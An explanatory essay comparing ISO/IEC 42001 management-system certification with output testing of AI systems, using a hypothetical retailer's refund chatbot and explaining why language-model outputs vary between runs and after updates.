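# Management-system certification and output testing for AI systems whose behaviour varies

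## What a management-system certificate says and what an output test says

Management-system certification and output testing are two ways for an organisation to show outsiders that it has its artificial intelligence (AI) systems under control. A management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures and records an organisation uses to direct part of its work. Management-system certification is a third party's written statement, after an audit, that this system meets a standard. For AI, the standard is usually ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2023. In output testing, someone runs the AI system itself on chosen inputs and judges what it produces against stated criteria.

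A hypothetical retailer has a customer-service chatbot that answers 1.2 million refund questions a year, and each wrong answer costs 200 euros. An insurer considering whether to cover the losses asks how often the chatbot gets a refund question wrong. The retailer responds by sending its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which does not give an error rate.

The insurer asked for a failure rate, meaning the share of runs, under stated conditions of use, whose output breaks a stated criterion. A run is one execution of the system on one input, here one customer's question. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chatbot gives 1,200 wrong answers a year, at a cost of 240,000 euros. At 1% the cost is 2.4 million euros, and at 3% it is 7.2 million. A consumer regulator would count misled customers instead of euros, but would need the same failure rate. The certificate is compatible with all three rates.

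### The vocabulary

Certificates and tests both fall under conformity assessment, which the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO, 2020) defines as the demonstration that something meets specified requirements. EU law has nearly the same definition, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026). A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general. It applies to what ISO calls an object, which can be a product, a service, a process, a set of data, a person or an organisation. Both "the retailer shall have a procedure for evaluating its AI systems" and "the chatbot shall answer fewer than 1 refund question in 200 wrongly" are specified requirements, but the object of the first is the retailer and the object of the second is the chatbot. Much of the confusion about certificates comes from losing track of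 which object a requirement applies to.

ISO defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. A result such as "wrong on 11 of 1,000 questions" is complete without a verdict, and whether 11 is too many depends on a requirement set separately. An audit gathers and evaluates information about an object to establish how far the object meets requirements that the parties fixed beforehand. Auditors can also audit products and services, but in management-system certification they audit the management system.

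Certification may follow, in which a third party that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user attests that the object meets the requirements. If the retailer made the same statement about itself, ISO would call it a declaration. An internal audit still counts as the retailer's own even if a hired consultant carries it out. Certification is meant to give assurance, but ISO adds that it is not in itself a contractual or other legal guarantee. An insurer that wants a promise about refund answers would have to write one into the contract.

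An accreditation body attests that a certification body, laboratory or inspection body is competent, impartial and consistent in a given activity. ISO does not issue certificates; outside certification bodies do. An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives the insurer only indirect evidence about the chatbot's refund answers. The accreditation body vouches for the certifier, the certifier vouches for the management system, and the management system is supposed to control the chatbot's behaviour.

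Accreditation bodies apply a different standard to each kind of body they assess. Four of these standards matter here.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What that body examines | In the chatbot case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certification bodies for management systems | An organisation's management system, by audit | The retailer's policies, roles, procedures and records for AI |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certification bodies for products, services and processes | A particular product, service or process, by a mix of audit, inspection and testing | The chatbot as a whole, against the requirements of a certification scheme |
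| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Characteristics of an item, by a set procedure | The share of refund questions that the chatbot gets wrong |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | An item's conformity with requirements, partly by professional judgement | The chatbot's design, or the data behind it |

*AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes of the German accreditation body DAkkS, assigns the organisation to audit under ISO/IEC 17021-1, and datasets, models and software to inspection under 17020 or testing under 17025. It assigns the complete AI system to product certification under 17065, in which a third party states that a particular product, service or process meets stated requirements. Product certification can draw on the audit, inspection and testing, and includes surveillance afterwards. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), adds requirements for bodies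 that certify to ISO/IEC 42001.

Two of the four standards are changing. ISO (2026) published a new edition of 17020 in March 2026, chiefly to simplify the categories of independence for inspection bodies. Those bodies have three years to move to it, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. The current edition of 17065 dates from 2012. Its revision has reached the final-draft stage, and DIN (2026), the German standards institute, ran a public enquiry on the text until 28 October 2026.

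Customers were confusing these standards long before anyone certified AI governance. In a letter of August 2005, the international association for laboratory accreditation described customers who kept asking laboratories for certification to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, when they really wanted accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 (ILAC, 2005). An ISO 9001 certificate shows that a laboratory manages quality, while accreditation shows that it is competent to produce the measurements the customer is paying for. An insurer makes the same mistake if it accepts the retailer's certificate as a reply to its question about wrong answers.

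### An organisation over a period, a version under stated conditions

A management-system certificate concerns an organisation over a period, and surveillance audits, which are periodic checks between full audits, keep it valid. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2015), certification demonstrates that the management system conforms to the specified requirements, can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, and has been put into effect.

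The certificate fits such different failure rates because the "stated policy and objectives" are the organisation's own. Suppose this retailer aims for at most 3% wrong refund answers and a competitor aims for 0.1%. Unless a law or the standard itself sets a tighter limit, both can run conforming management systems, meet their targets and hold the same certificate, even if the retailer loses thirty times as much money per question.

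Outputs do come into the audit, though. ISO allows auditors to class a failing as major if it raises significant doubt that products or services will meet specified requirements. An auditor who finds records of a chatbot missing its own target month after month has good grounds to object. But the auditor has to come across those records. Every audit looks at a sample of what goes on in the management system, and ISO notes that for this reason it cannot guarantee complete conformity. The certified organisation, and not the certifier, remains responsible for conforming. It also pays the certifier, which ISO acknowledges as a potential threat to impartiality. (A laboratory that the retailer hires to test the chatbot has the same problem.)

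In *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), the association of accreditation bodies, state the expected outcome that a certified organisation "consistently provides products that meet customer and applicable statutory and regulatory requirements". They add that certification does not necessarily ensure 100% product conformity and does not mean that the product itself is certified. An insurer can do little with this, because "consistently" has no number attached, and a chatbot that is right 99.9% of the time and one that is right 97% of the time both fall short of 100%. A more general document replaced the statement in 2019, according to IAF's *Expected outcomes of management systems certification* (2019).

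For food safety, IAF and ISO's *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000* has a similar list of things that certification does not mean. A certified food company may still have to recall products, its products are not themselves certified, and the certification body has not verified that the company complies with every regulation. Certifiers enforce the same distinction in their rules on logos. NQA, for example, forbids clients to put its management-system marks on products, packaging or laboratory test reports.

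An output test measures how one version of an AI system behaves under stated conditions. A version is a fixed combination of model, prompts, tools, settings and safeguards. The conditions include which questions the testers chose, how many times they ran each one and how they decided whether an answer was wrong. If the testers used clear questions with complete order numbers, the result may not predict how well the system answers customers who leave out details.

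This narrowness matters more for AI systems because they are non-deterministic and get updated. A non-deterministic system can produce different outputs from the same input. For example, a chatbot that answers a refund question correctly may answer the same question wrongly an hour later. An update is any change to the model, prompts, tools, settings or safeguards, and it creates a new version of the system.

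Because the system's behaviour varies, one correct answer to a test question is weak evidence that its next answer to the same question will be correct. A failure rate measured in March applies to the version running then. The retailer keeps its certificate when it edits a prompt, because the management system is still the same, but the insurer's losses depend on the new version.

A test result is also incomplete, because it doesn't show what the retailer will do when things go wrong. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 1% to 3%. The extra wrong answers cost about 92,000 euros if the retailer notices within a week, and 2.4 million if it takes six months. An audit of the organisation is a sensible way to check whether anyone is watching for failures, whether complaints reach someone who can act, and whether the retailer can return to the old version. The insurer therefore has reason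 to want both kinds of evidence, even if the test result is excellent.

### Three claims about substitution

People who argue that a certificate takes care of testing may mean that it can replace tests, that it can reduce the testing needed, or that it shows the organisation runs tests. These claims need different evidence, but support for one is often mistaken for support for another.

There is a serious argument for assessing a manufacturer's management system instead of testing its product. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, presents it in a passage on medical devices. Under the EU's former directives, the bodies that assessed devices containing software expected manufacturers to submit their full quality system for assessment, even where the law offered routes based on examining the product.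 The reasoning was that nobody can test software exhaustively, so product checks give too little assurance, and that the only way to ensure safety and performance was to assess whether the manufacturer used state-of-the-art processes to develop the software and monitor it after release. The newer regulations do not require a full quality-system assessment, but CEN-CENELEC know of no maker of software devices that chooses a route without one.

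The premise is true, but it does not fully support the conclusion. Because exhaustive testing is impossible, no test can prove that the chatbot never fails. But the insurer asked only for a failure rate, which a well-chosen sample of refund questions can estimate without covering every possible question. The argument is stronger for rare and very costly failures, which a sample of practical size may miss altogether. Even then, it does not fully support audits, since auditors also work from samples, and they sample an organisation's records and practices rather than the chatbot's answers.

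Kuch and Kirmes reach a similar position for a different reason. They point out that there are no agreed and scientifically proven measures of properties like robustness or bias in data for complex "black-box" models, such as deep neural networks. Without a common measure, two laboratories cannot produce comparable results, so assessors have to work indirectly, through the management system and monitoring. An organisation can still monitor the conditions in which it uses the model and control some of the inputs and outputs. They conclude that, for such systems, certificates for AI management systems are "the only trust anchor available".

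This seems right about robustness in general but wrong about the chatbot. A person with the retailer's refund policy can usually tell whether a refund answer is correct, so the insurer can count wrong answers without an international measure of robustness. Kuch and Kirmes write that a management system fills the gap only indirectly and to a certain extent, and they call for standard test methods. They also work for an institution whose business depends on trust in accredited certificates, which is a reason to examine the word "only" closely.

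The claim that a certificate can reduce the need for testing is more modest and harder to judge. An insurer might pay for one independent test of the chatbot, then accept the retailer's own tests after small changes to the prompt, because a certified management system makes it likely that the retailer runs those tests and reports them honestly. This arrangement could be reasonable, but it depends on certified organisations behaving better between outside checks, which is an empirical matter that no definition in a standard can establish. It also assumes that somebody has already measured a failure rate.

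The retailer's test results may also not be comparable with those of other companies. Kuch and Kirmes distinguish the tests that developers run while building a system from tests fit for conformity assessment, which need standard, validated methods so that results can be compared across systems. The retailer's figure of 1% and a competitor's figure of 2% may differ only because the competitor's test questions are harder, so an insurer that sets premiums on such figures would reward companies for using easy tests.

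The least demanding claim about a certificate is that it shows tests are being done. An audit is well suited to checking this, because auditors examine procedures, responsibilities and records. For ISO 9001, IAF and ISO list monitoring and controlling the defined characteristics of its products among the things to expect of a certified organisation. In the chatbot case, an auditor could establish that the retailer has a test procedure, that someone followed it before a particular update, and that someone acted on the result. How much of this an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would establish depends on what that standard requires and which records the auditor picks.

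Even a thorough audit of this kind would not give the insurer a failure rate, but it would give the insurer good reason to think that the retailer has one on file. The insurer would have to get it from the retailer, because ISO requires certification bodies not to disclose their clients' confidential information.

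## How an ISO/IEC 42001 audit works and how far it reaches outputs

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can check the retailer's records of testing its chatbot but does not measure the chatbot's error rate. The retailer chooses the limit for wrong refund answers. The reason, according to a Speeki white paper for companies seeking certification, is that ISO/IEC 42001 specifies how an organisation should manage its AI activities, whereas a technical standard would specify such things as accuracy thresholds.

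Clauses 4 to 10 of the standard contain requirements that every certified organisation has to meet. Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures for keeping a risk in check, and the organisation selects from them. Annex B gives guidance on putting each control into practice. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is a word-for-word adoption of the standard. CEN approved the same text as a European standard in March 2026, according to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). (A separate standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management systems that the EU AI Act requires.)

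### Scope, risks and the choice of controls

Clause 4 requires the retailer to set the boundaries of its AI management system and document them as the system's scope. In doing so, the retailer must consider its own circumstances and the requirements of customers, regulators and other interested parties. The scope can cover one AI system or many. It can also cover only part of a company, in which case "organization" throughout the standard means that part alone.

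A company can therefore easily leave a system out of the scope. The retailer could certify the department that forecasts stock levels while a different department runs the chatbot, and the certificate would be genuine. Clause 4 only requires the retailer to consider what customers need, so an auditor who thought this scope neglected those needs would find it hard to fail the retailer. A scope can also exclude part of a system. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) describes an invented robot company whose scope excluded the network that carries commands and stop messages to its machines. An insurer that receives a certificate should read the scope first.

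Under clause 5, top management assigns responsibilities and adopts an AI policy that must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. Clause 6 covers planning, including most of the decisions that matter for the chatbot. The retailer assesses what could go wrong, the consequences for itself, individuals and society, and, "where applicable", the likelihood. It could estimate the likelihood of a wrong refund answer by testing the chatbot on 2,000 questions, or by having someone in a meeting judge it to be low. An auditor has some grounds to object to the second approach, because the method must be able to produce consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated, but clause 6 does not require a measured rate.

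The retailer also carries out an impact assessment of how the chatbot's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and societies. This assessment would have to cover customers who give up valid claims because of a wrong answer. The retailer uses the results in its risk assessment.

Next the retailer chooses its controls and compares them with Annex A to check that it has not missed any necessary ones. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

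*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) groups the 38 controls under nine objectives. Three controls concern AI policies, two internal roles and the reporting of concerns, five resources, four impact assessment, nine the life cycle of AI systems, five data, four information for users and other outsiders, three the use of AI, and three suppliers and customers. Few of them deal directly with a system's outputs. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* matches Annex A to the checks in AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore. It matches the robustness checks only to life-cycle and data controls, and the controls on policies and suppliers to checks on organisation and accountability.

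Clause 7 covers resources, staff competence, communication and documents. Clause 8 requires the retailer to carry out its plans, control changes and suppliers, and repeat its assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. Clause 9 covers measurement, internal audits and management reviews. Clause 10 covers correcting failings.

### From document review to surveillance

Tamura's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (2025) describes the audit from the perspective of Schellman, a certification body. In stage 1, which typically takes one or two days, auditors read the scope, policies, assessment methods and statement of applicability, and meet the people responsible. They also point out weaknesses that could later become formal findings. Stage 2 usually follows 4 to 12 weeks later and lasts from three days to nine or more. The auditors check whether the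 retailer does what its documents describe, again by reading documents and meeting staff.

According to Tamura, the initial audit covers the whole management system and every Annex A control in scope. Auditors see only some of the records behind each control, though, because every audit works by sampling. Suppose the retailer updated its chatbot 40 times in the past year and skipped the required test for 4 of those updates. An auditor who checks the files on 5 randomly chosen updates has a 57% chance of missing all 4 (36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36). Auditors need not pick at random, and a good one would first check the updates that came just before a jump in complaints. But finding a skipped test would still leave the chatbot's error rate unknown, because the sample consists of records about tests.

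Auditors record a failing as a nonconformity, which is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results and minor otherwise. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems* (2015), the general rules known as ISO/IEC 17021-1, several minor nonconformities on the same requirement can add up to a major one. Before issuing a certificate, a certifier normally wants proof that the client has fixed any major nonconformity, but accepts a plan for fixing a minor one.

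The certificate lasts three years if the retailer passes annual surveillance audits. Tamura writes that these audits take two to five days or more, and that auditors often check only a sample of the controls. A chatbot whose prompt changes every week goes through about 50 versions between audits.

### Who may carry out the audit

ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), the companion standard ISO/IEC 42006, sets minimum qualifications for auditors. Each auditor needs an education equivalent to university level, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. They also need 24 hours of training and recent audit experience, as little as ten audit days in the past five years. Team leaders should have taken part in three ISO/IEC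 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027 they may count three audits of information-security management systems instead.

A year of AI work is probably enough for an auditor to notice that a test plan has no release criterion, but it is little preparation for judging whether 300 easy questions support a claim of 3% wrong answers. ISO/IEC 42006 requires an audit team to know about subjects including machine learning, data quality and bias, and to be able to trace signs of serious incidents back to the part of the management system that failed. Its list of required knowledge does not mention the statistics of testing.

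The rules on independence are stricter. A certifier may not advise an ISO/IEC 42001 client on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk, conduct its internal audits under another name, or outsource the certification work. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors need that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access.

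Certifiers also need insurance or equivalent cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. ISO/IEC 42006 specifies that this covers damage from breaches of organisational obligations when a client fails to comply with ISO/IEC 42001, not product liability. An insurer seeking to recover the cost of wrong refund answers from the certifier could therefore expect little from this cover.

### The controls closest to the chatbot's answers

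Four parts of the standard come near to the chatbot's outputs.

| Requirement | What the auditor looks at | Who sets the pass threshold | Who runs the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation (control A.6.2.4) | Test methods, choice of test questions, release criteria and results | The retailer | The retailer, in its own tests |
| Operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6) | Performance figures from live use, repairs and update procedures | The retailer | Customers |
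| Event logs (A.6.2.8) | Whether logging is on during use, what it captures and how long the retailer keeps it | No threshold; the retailer decides which events to log | Customers |
| Performance evaluation (clause 9.1) | What the retailer measures, how and when, and the recorded results | The retailer | Depends on what the retailer chose to measure |

The auditor does not appear in the last column. Tamura's account has no step in which auditors put their own questions to an AI system, and these parts of ISO/IEC 42001 do not call for one. An auditor may well ask to watch staff run a test. (Some newer certification schemes, such as AIUC-1, do require repeated testing.)

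Of the four controls, verification and validation is the closest to output testing. It requires the retailer to "define and document" its measures and to specify criteria for using them. On its own, this wording would allow a test plan that nobody carries out. Annex B only recommends evaluating the system against its criteria, since it uses "should", ISO's term for a recommendation. Clause 8 closes most of the gap by requiring the retailer to implement the controls it chose and to keep enough records to give confidence that it did.

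Annex B mentions "acceptable error rates" as a possible basis for the evaluation plan but gives no figure. If a system cannot meet its criteria, the organisation should reconsider or manage several things, including the system's performance requirements. The retailer could therefore respond to a failed test by raising the limit from 3% to 6%, as long as it documents the change and deals with the effects on customers.

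Annex B suggests monitoring AI systems with measures such as success rates and error rates. The organisation should decide which values are acceptable, taking into account expert advice and existing practices that don't use AI. One example in the guidance is the F1 score, a number between 0 and 1 that falls when a classifier raises false alarms or misses real cases. The organisation decides whether the score suits its system and, if so, what value the system must reach. The annex also gives good guidance on test conditions. Assessments should resemble real use as closely as possible, and monitoring should detect drift, a change in performance caused by changes in the incoming data.

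Event logs can be used to estimate an error rate. They can include the time of each use, the data the system worked on and any outputs outside its intended range. But a wrong refund answer usually looks like a right one, so someone has to compare it with the refund policy to find the error. An auditor could check 20 logged answers this way in an hour, though the standard doesn't require it. Even with this check, if the error rate were 5%, there would be a 36% chance that all 20 answers were correct.

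Clause 9.1 is broader and vaguer. "Performance" in the standard can mean the results of an AI system or of the management system, and the retailer decides what to measure. It could, for example, count how many employees have finished their AI training. The clause does require methods that ensure valid results, where applicable, so an auditor could object if the test questions look too easy.

### A conforming chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time

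Suppose the retailer's call-centre staff get 6% of refund questions wrong. The retailer sets 6% as the chatbot's error limit, citing the guidance on comparison with existing practice. It records in its impact assessment that some customers will lose money, and it sets up a way for them to complain. Managers accept the remaining risk. Tests before release show 5% wrong answers, monthly checks of live conversations show the same, and the records are complete. An auditor would have little to object to, even though the chatbot gives 60,000 wrong answers a year, at a cost of 12 million euros.

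The same 5% would lead to a nonconformity if the auditor found, for example, that:

- the documented limit was 3%, the monthly checks showed 5%, and nobody had looked for the cause or considered corrective action (clauses 8.1 and 10.2)
- the statement of applicability included verification and validation, but the retailer had no criteria for judging the chatbot's answers (A.6.2.4)
- an update went live without passing the test that the deployment plan required (A.6.2.5)
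- the retailer reported 2% because its staff tested only the easiest questions, so its method did not give valid results (clause 9.1).

All of these findings concern what the retailer did about the error rate. Exceeding the limit is not necessarily a nonconformity if the retailer noticed, responded and kept records of both. The first finding would probably count as major if the problem had gone on for months. An auditor is most likely to miss the last one, because the paperwork would look fine.

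However, an outsider can introduce a limit on wrong answers into the audit. The AI policy has to commit the retailer to meeting applicable requirements, and the retailer's AI objectives have to take those requirements into account. If a law or the insurer's contract caps wrong answers at 1%, the retailer would struggle to defend setting its own limit at 6%, and the auditor would have a figure to compare with the records. Setting such a cap may be the most useful thing an insurer can do with the standard, although the auditor would still rely on the retailer's own measurements.

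### What a certificate may claim

Surve and colleagues write that ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system. This is a sound inference from what the standards cover. The stated scope of ISO/IEC 42001 is the management system. According to its introduction, an organisation that conforms can generate evidence of its "responsibility and accountability" in its role. Under ISO/IEC 42006, every certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. It must also identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, so the insurer knows which document to ask for.

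NQA's ban on putting its marks on products reflects a rule in ISO/IEC 17021-1 that ISO/IEC 42006 carries over. An older edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1, quoted by Sidney Vianna in the forum thread *CB Registration Marks*, also bars any other use that people may interpret as denoting product conformity. Citation ISO Certification's *CIC Certification Representation Policy* (2023) extends the rule to services. A client that mentions its certified management system on packaging may not imply that the product, process or service is certified. Bureau Veritas lets clients show the mark on a web page about a product from a certified site, but may require an explanatory statement. The retailer could therefore announce on its website that it has a certified AI management system, but a badge inside the chat window would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

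The standards let the certificate stand in for other work in one case. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006, a body that certifies AI products can use the certificate as an input "to avoid double tests". This can reasonably spare the retailer a second audit of its management system, but it cannot replace a test of the chatbot's answers, because the first audit did not include one.

Certification bodies make a broader case for the certificate. DNV's *Navigating AI Governance and Assurance* starts from a "trust gap", in which people hesitate to rely on AI when they cannot tell how it reaches decisions. DNV adds that nobody can predict every outcome at the design stage. A company therefore needs a structured way to assign responsibility and keep assessing performance, and certification shows outsiders that it has one. DNV pictures this as a "pyramid of assurance", in which management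 systems support the AI products built on top of them.

Much of this is right, since an audit can check that someone is watching for failures. But DNV, which sells the certificates, also lists demonstrating that a company's AI systems are trustworthy as one of the standard's objectives, and writes that a well-implemented management system "will ensure" the ethical use of data. The company whose chatbot is wrong 5% of the time has a well-implemented management system by the standard's own criteria, yet few customers would call the chatbot trustworthy. It is easier to defend Tamura's claim that certification can signal that an organisation makes trustworthy AI governance a priority. The value of that signal depends on whether certified organisations perform better, and most of the evidence on this comes from older standards.

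### Conformity and assurance in CEDAR-42001

Surve and colleagues designed CEDAR-42001 to get more out of the evidence that auditors already collect on AI systems that control physical machines. The method splits clauses 4 to 10 into 159 questions. An assessor codes the evidence on each question, and 26 rules turn the codes into a finding, such as conformity or a major nonconformity. A second stage leaves this finding unchanged and adds a diagnosis of which part of the machine or organisation the evidence concerns, how mature the practice is, how mature it ought to be given the danger, and what to do next. The assessor scores maturity from 0 to 4 on five dimensions, including monitoring, improvement and "cross-layer integration", which is how well a practice connects the parts of the system.

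They applied this to Meridian Robotics, their invented robot company, which had reliable emergency stops but did not monitor how its AI models performed in service. Of the 159 findings, 143 (89.9%) were conformities. Only 49 of those (34.3%) reached "high assurance", meaning an average score of at least 2.5 on monitoring, improvement and cross-layer integration. Under four other definitions of high assurance, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%.

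These percentages describe a company that the researchers made up and graded on their own scale, so they don't show how common such gaps are. Meridian also had seven major nonconformities, which it would have to fix before any certifier signed off. The example does show how an organisation can satisfy a requirement with very little monitoring. Even "high assurance" is not equivalent to a test result, because it is based on the same documents as the finding of conformity. Surve and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the method as a way of deciding where technical testing should follow.

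They also applied it to a real accident in San Francisco in October 2023, when another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it. From the public record, Surve and colleagues could answer 51 of their 159 questions, and 50 of the answers were nonconformities. The high share of nonconformities is unsurprising, because accident reports concentrate on what went wrong. The 108 unanswered questions show how little of a management system is visible from outside.

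The failings fell into four areas: Cruise's governance and disclosure, the car's failure to keep track of the pedestrian, the control logic that made the car pull over, and remote assistance that could not intervene in time. The method rated both a disclosure failing and the pull-over manoeuvre as major nonconformities. Because the two need very different repairs, the second stage of the method separates them, which an ordinary list of findings would not do.

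None of this shows that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would have prevented the accident. The standard came out two months later, and Surve and colleagues used the same reports to code the evidence and to interpret the results. An auditor working to a similar standard beforehand could have asked whether Cruise had tested the pull-over manoeuvre with a person under the car, and learning that it hadn't would have been valuable. But someone would still have had to run the test to learn what the car would do. For perception and control, the method itself recommends this kind of work, including a wider range of scenarios and validation of the control logic.

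## Why outputs vary between runs and change with updates

The answers from the retailer's chatbot vary from run to run even when nobody changes the system. A change, possibly made at another company, can also make it fail more often. For an insurer, such changes are the bigger worry, but the run-to-run variation makes them harder to detect.

### Sampling and temperature

The chatbot runs on a large language model, which writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual formula:

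P(i) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the draw favours high scores.

Suppose the retailer accepts returns for 30 days, and the chatbot has just written "You can return this within". At a temperature of 1, "30" has a probability of 90% and "14" has 10%, so the odds are 9 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 81 to 1, and "14" comes up 1.2% of the time. Doubling it to 2 cuts the odds to 3 to 1, and "14" comes up 25% of the time. A wrong token tends to make the rest of the answer wrong too, because each token depends on the ones before it. After writing "14", the chatbot will probably turn away a customer who bought the item three weeks ago.

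A low temperature reduces variation much less when two tokens are almost equally likely. At a temperature of 0.1, odds of 9 to 1 become about 3.5 billion to 1, but odds of 1.1 to 1 become only 2.6 to 1, so the model still picks the less likely token 28% of the time. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same opinion-survey questions to GPT-3.5 twice at a temperature of 0.1. The two sets of answers differed on 2.8% of questions for one version of the model and on 7.0% for another.

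### Variation at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) says this should give the same output every time, "at least theoretically". In practice, the scores vary slightly between runs. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three digits, (1230 + 4) + 4 gives 1230, because each 4 is rounded away, whereas 1230 + (4 + 4) gives 1240. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a small rounding difference can change which one the software takes.

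*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines Lab post by Horace He, attributes the change in order between runs to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics chip splits up its sums. A customer can therefore get a different refund answer because the server happened to be busy. For language models, the post rejects the common explanation that the chip's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gives results that match to the last bit.

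Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

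The fix slows the model down. On a smaller model and one chip, 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. Improving one component cut that to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than the standard software. Thinking Machines Lab attributes much of the slowdown to unoptimised code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that builds on this work, and *LLM-42* (2026) proposes another approach. If the retailer also wants a temperature above zero, it has to fix the seed of the random number generator, because batch-independent routines control the rounding but not the random draw, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

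Most businesses rent a model through an API, an interface for sending requests to someone else's servers, and cannot install such routines themselves. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for near-ties on 131 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which customers reach a particular model. They sent each endpoint up to 2,000 very short prompts, three times each, at temperature zero. On 78% of the endpoints, at least one prompt produced different first words. Because they were looking for such prompts, the figure doesn't show how often an ordinary question gets varying answers, but it does show that temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical output. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still listed regression tests and automated graders among the tools that wrongly rely on temperature zero for repeatable output.

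### Wording and long tasks

Customers rarely type the same sentence twice. A reworded question is a new input, so a different answer to it is not strictly non-determinism, but a wrong answer still costs the retailer the same 200 euros. Wording can greatly affect accuracy. When Chen and colleagues asked the March 2023 version of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime, an instruction to think step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. The same instruction barely changed the June version's accuracy, which was 51.0% without it and 51.1% with it.

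That instruction is a bigger change than most customers' rephrasings, but it shows why Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), computer scientists at Princeton, ask whether an evaluation measures the model or "an artifact of your prompt". Testers can reduce the effect of any one wording by trying several. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote most test questions in six versions and counted each group of six as one item in the statistics, because answers within a group tend to agree.

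Variation can build up more in an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a database or a payment service. Suppose the retailer lets its chatbot issue refunds, a task with 20 steps that each go right 99% of the time. If a single error ruins the task, the agent succeeds only 82% of the time (0.99 to the power of 20). This is a rough estimate at best, because agents can notice and correct some errors, and an early error can make later ones more likely.

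An agent's attempts can differ because of ambiguous instructions or because it chooses a different plan each time, both of which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) considers alongside randomness. Resource use can vary as well. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an agent that makes 3 tool calls on one run and 47 on an identical request.

Average scores hide much of this. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of a coding agent on 32 test scenarios, with a mid-range model that the researchers picked because it was likely to show variation. The agent passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and got mixed results on the other 16. Yet its overall quality score, about 67 out of 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points across the runs. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports similar stability for two other agents, whose success rates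 had standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points over three complete reruns. The ups and downs on individual tasks largely cancelled out. (Many developers never see them, because they run each test once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises this habit.)

Random variation largely cancels out for an insurer too. At a steady failure rate of 1%, the retailer can expect 12,000 wrong answers a year. If the failures are independent, the actual total will rarely differ from that by more than about 220, or 44,000 euros on an expected loss of 2.4 million. Random variation within one version therefore makes testing harder and harms particular customers, but on its own it hardly affects the yearly loss.

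### Repeatable but wrong

A deterministic system gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, but that answer can be wrong. A chatbot might say "14 days" every time when the policy is 30. In the Feynman experiment, by contrast, both continuations were true because Queens is part of New York City, so the variation at that point did no harm.

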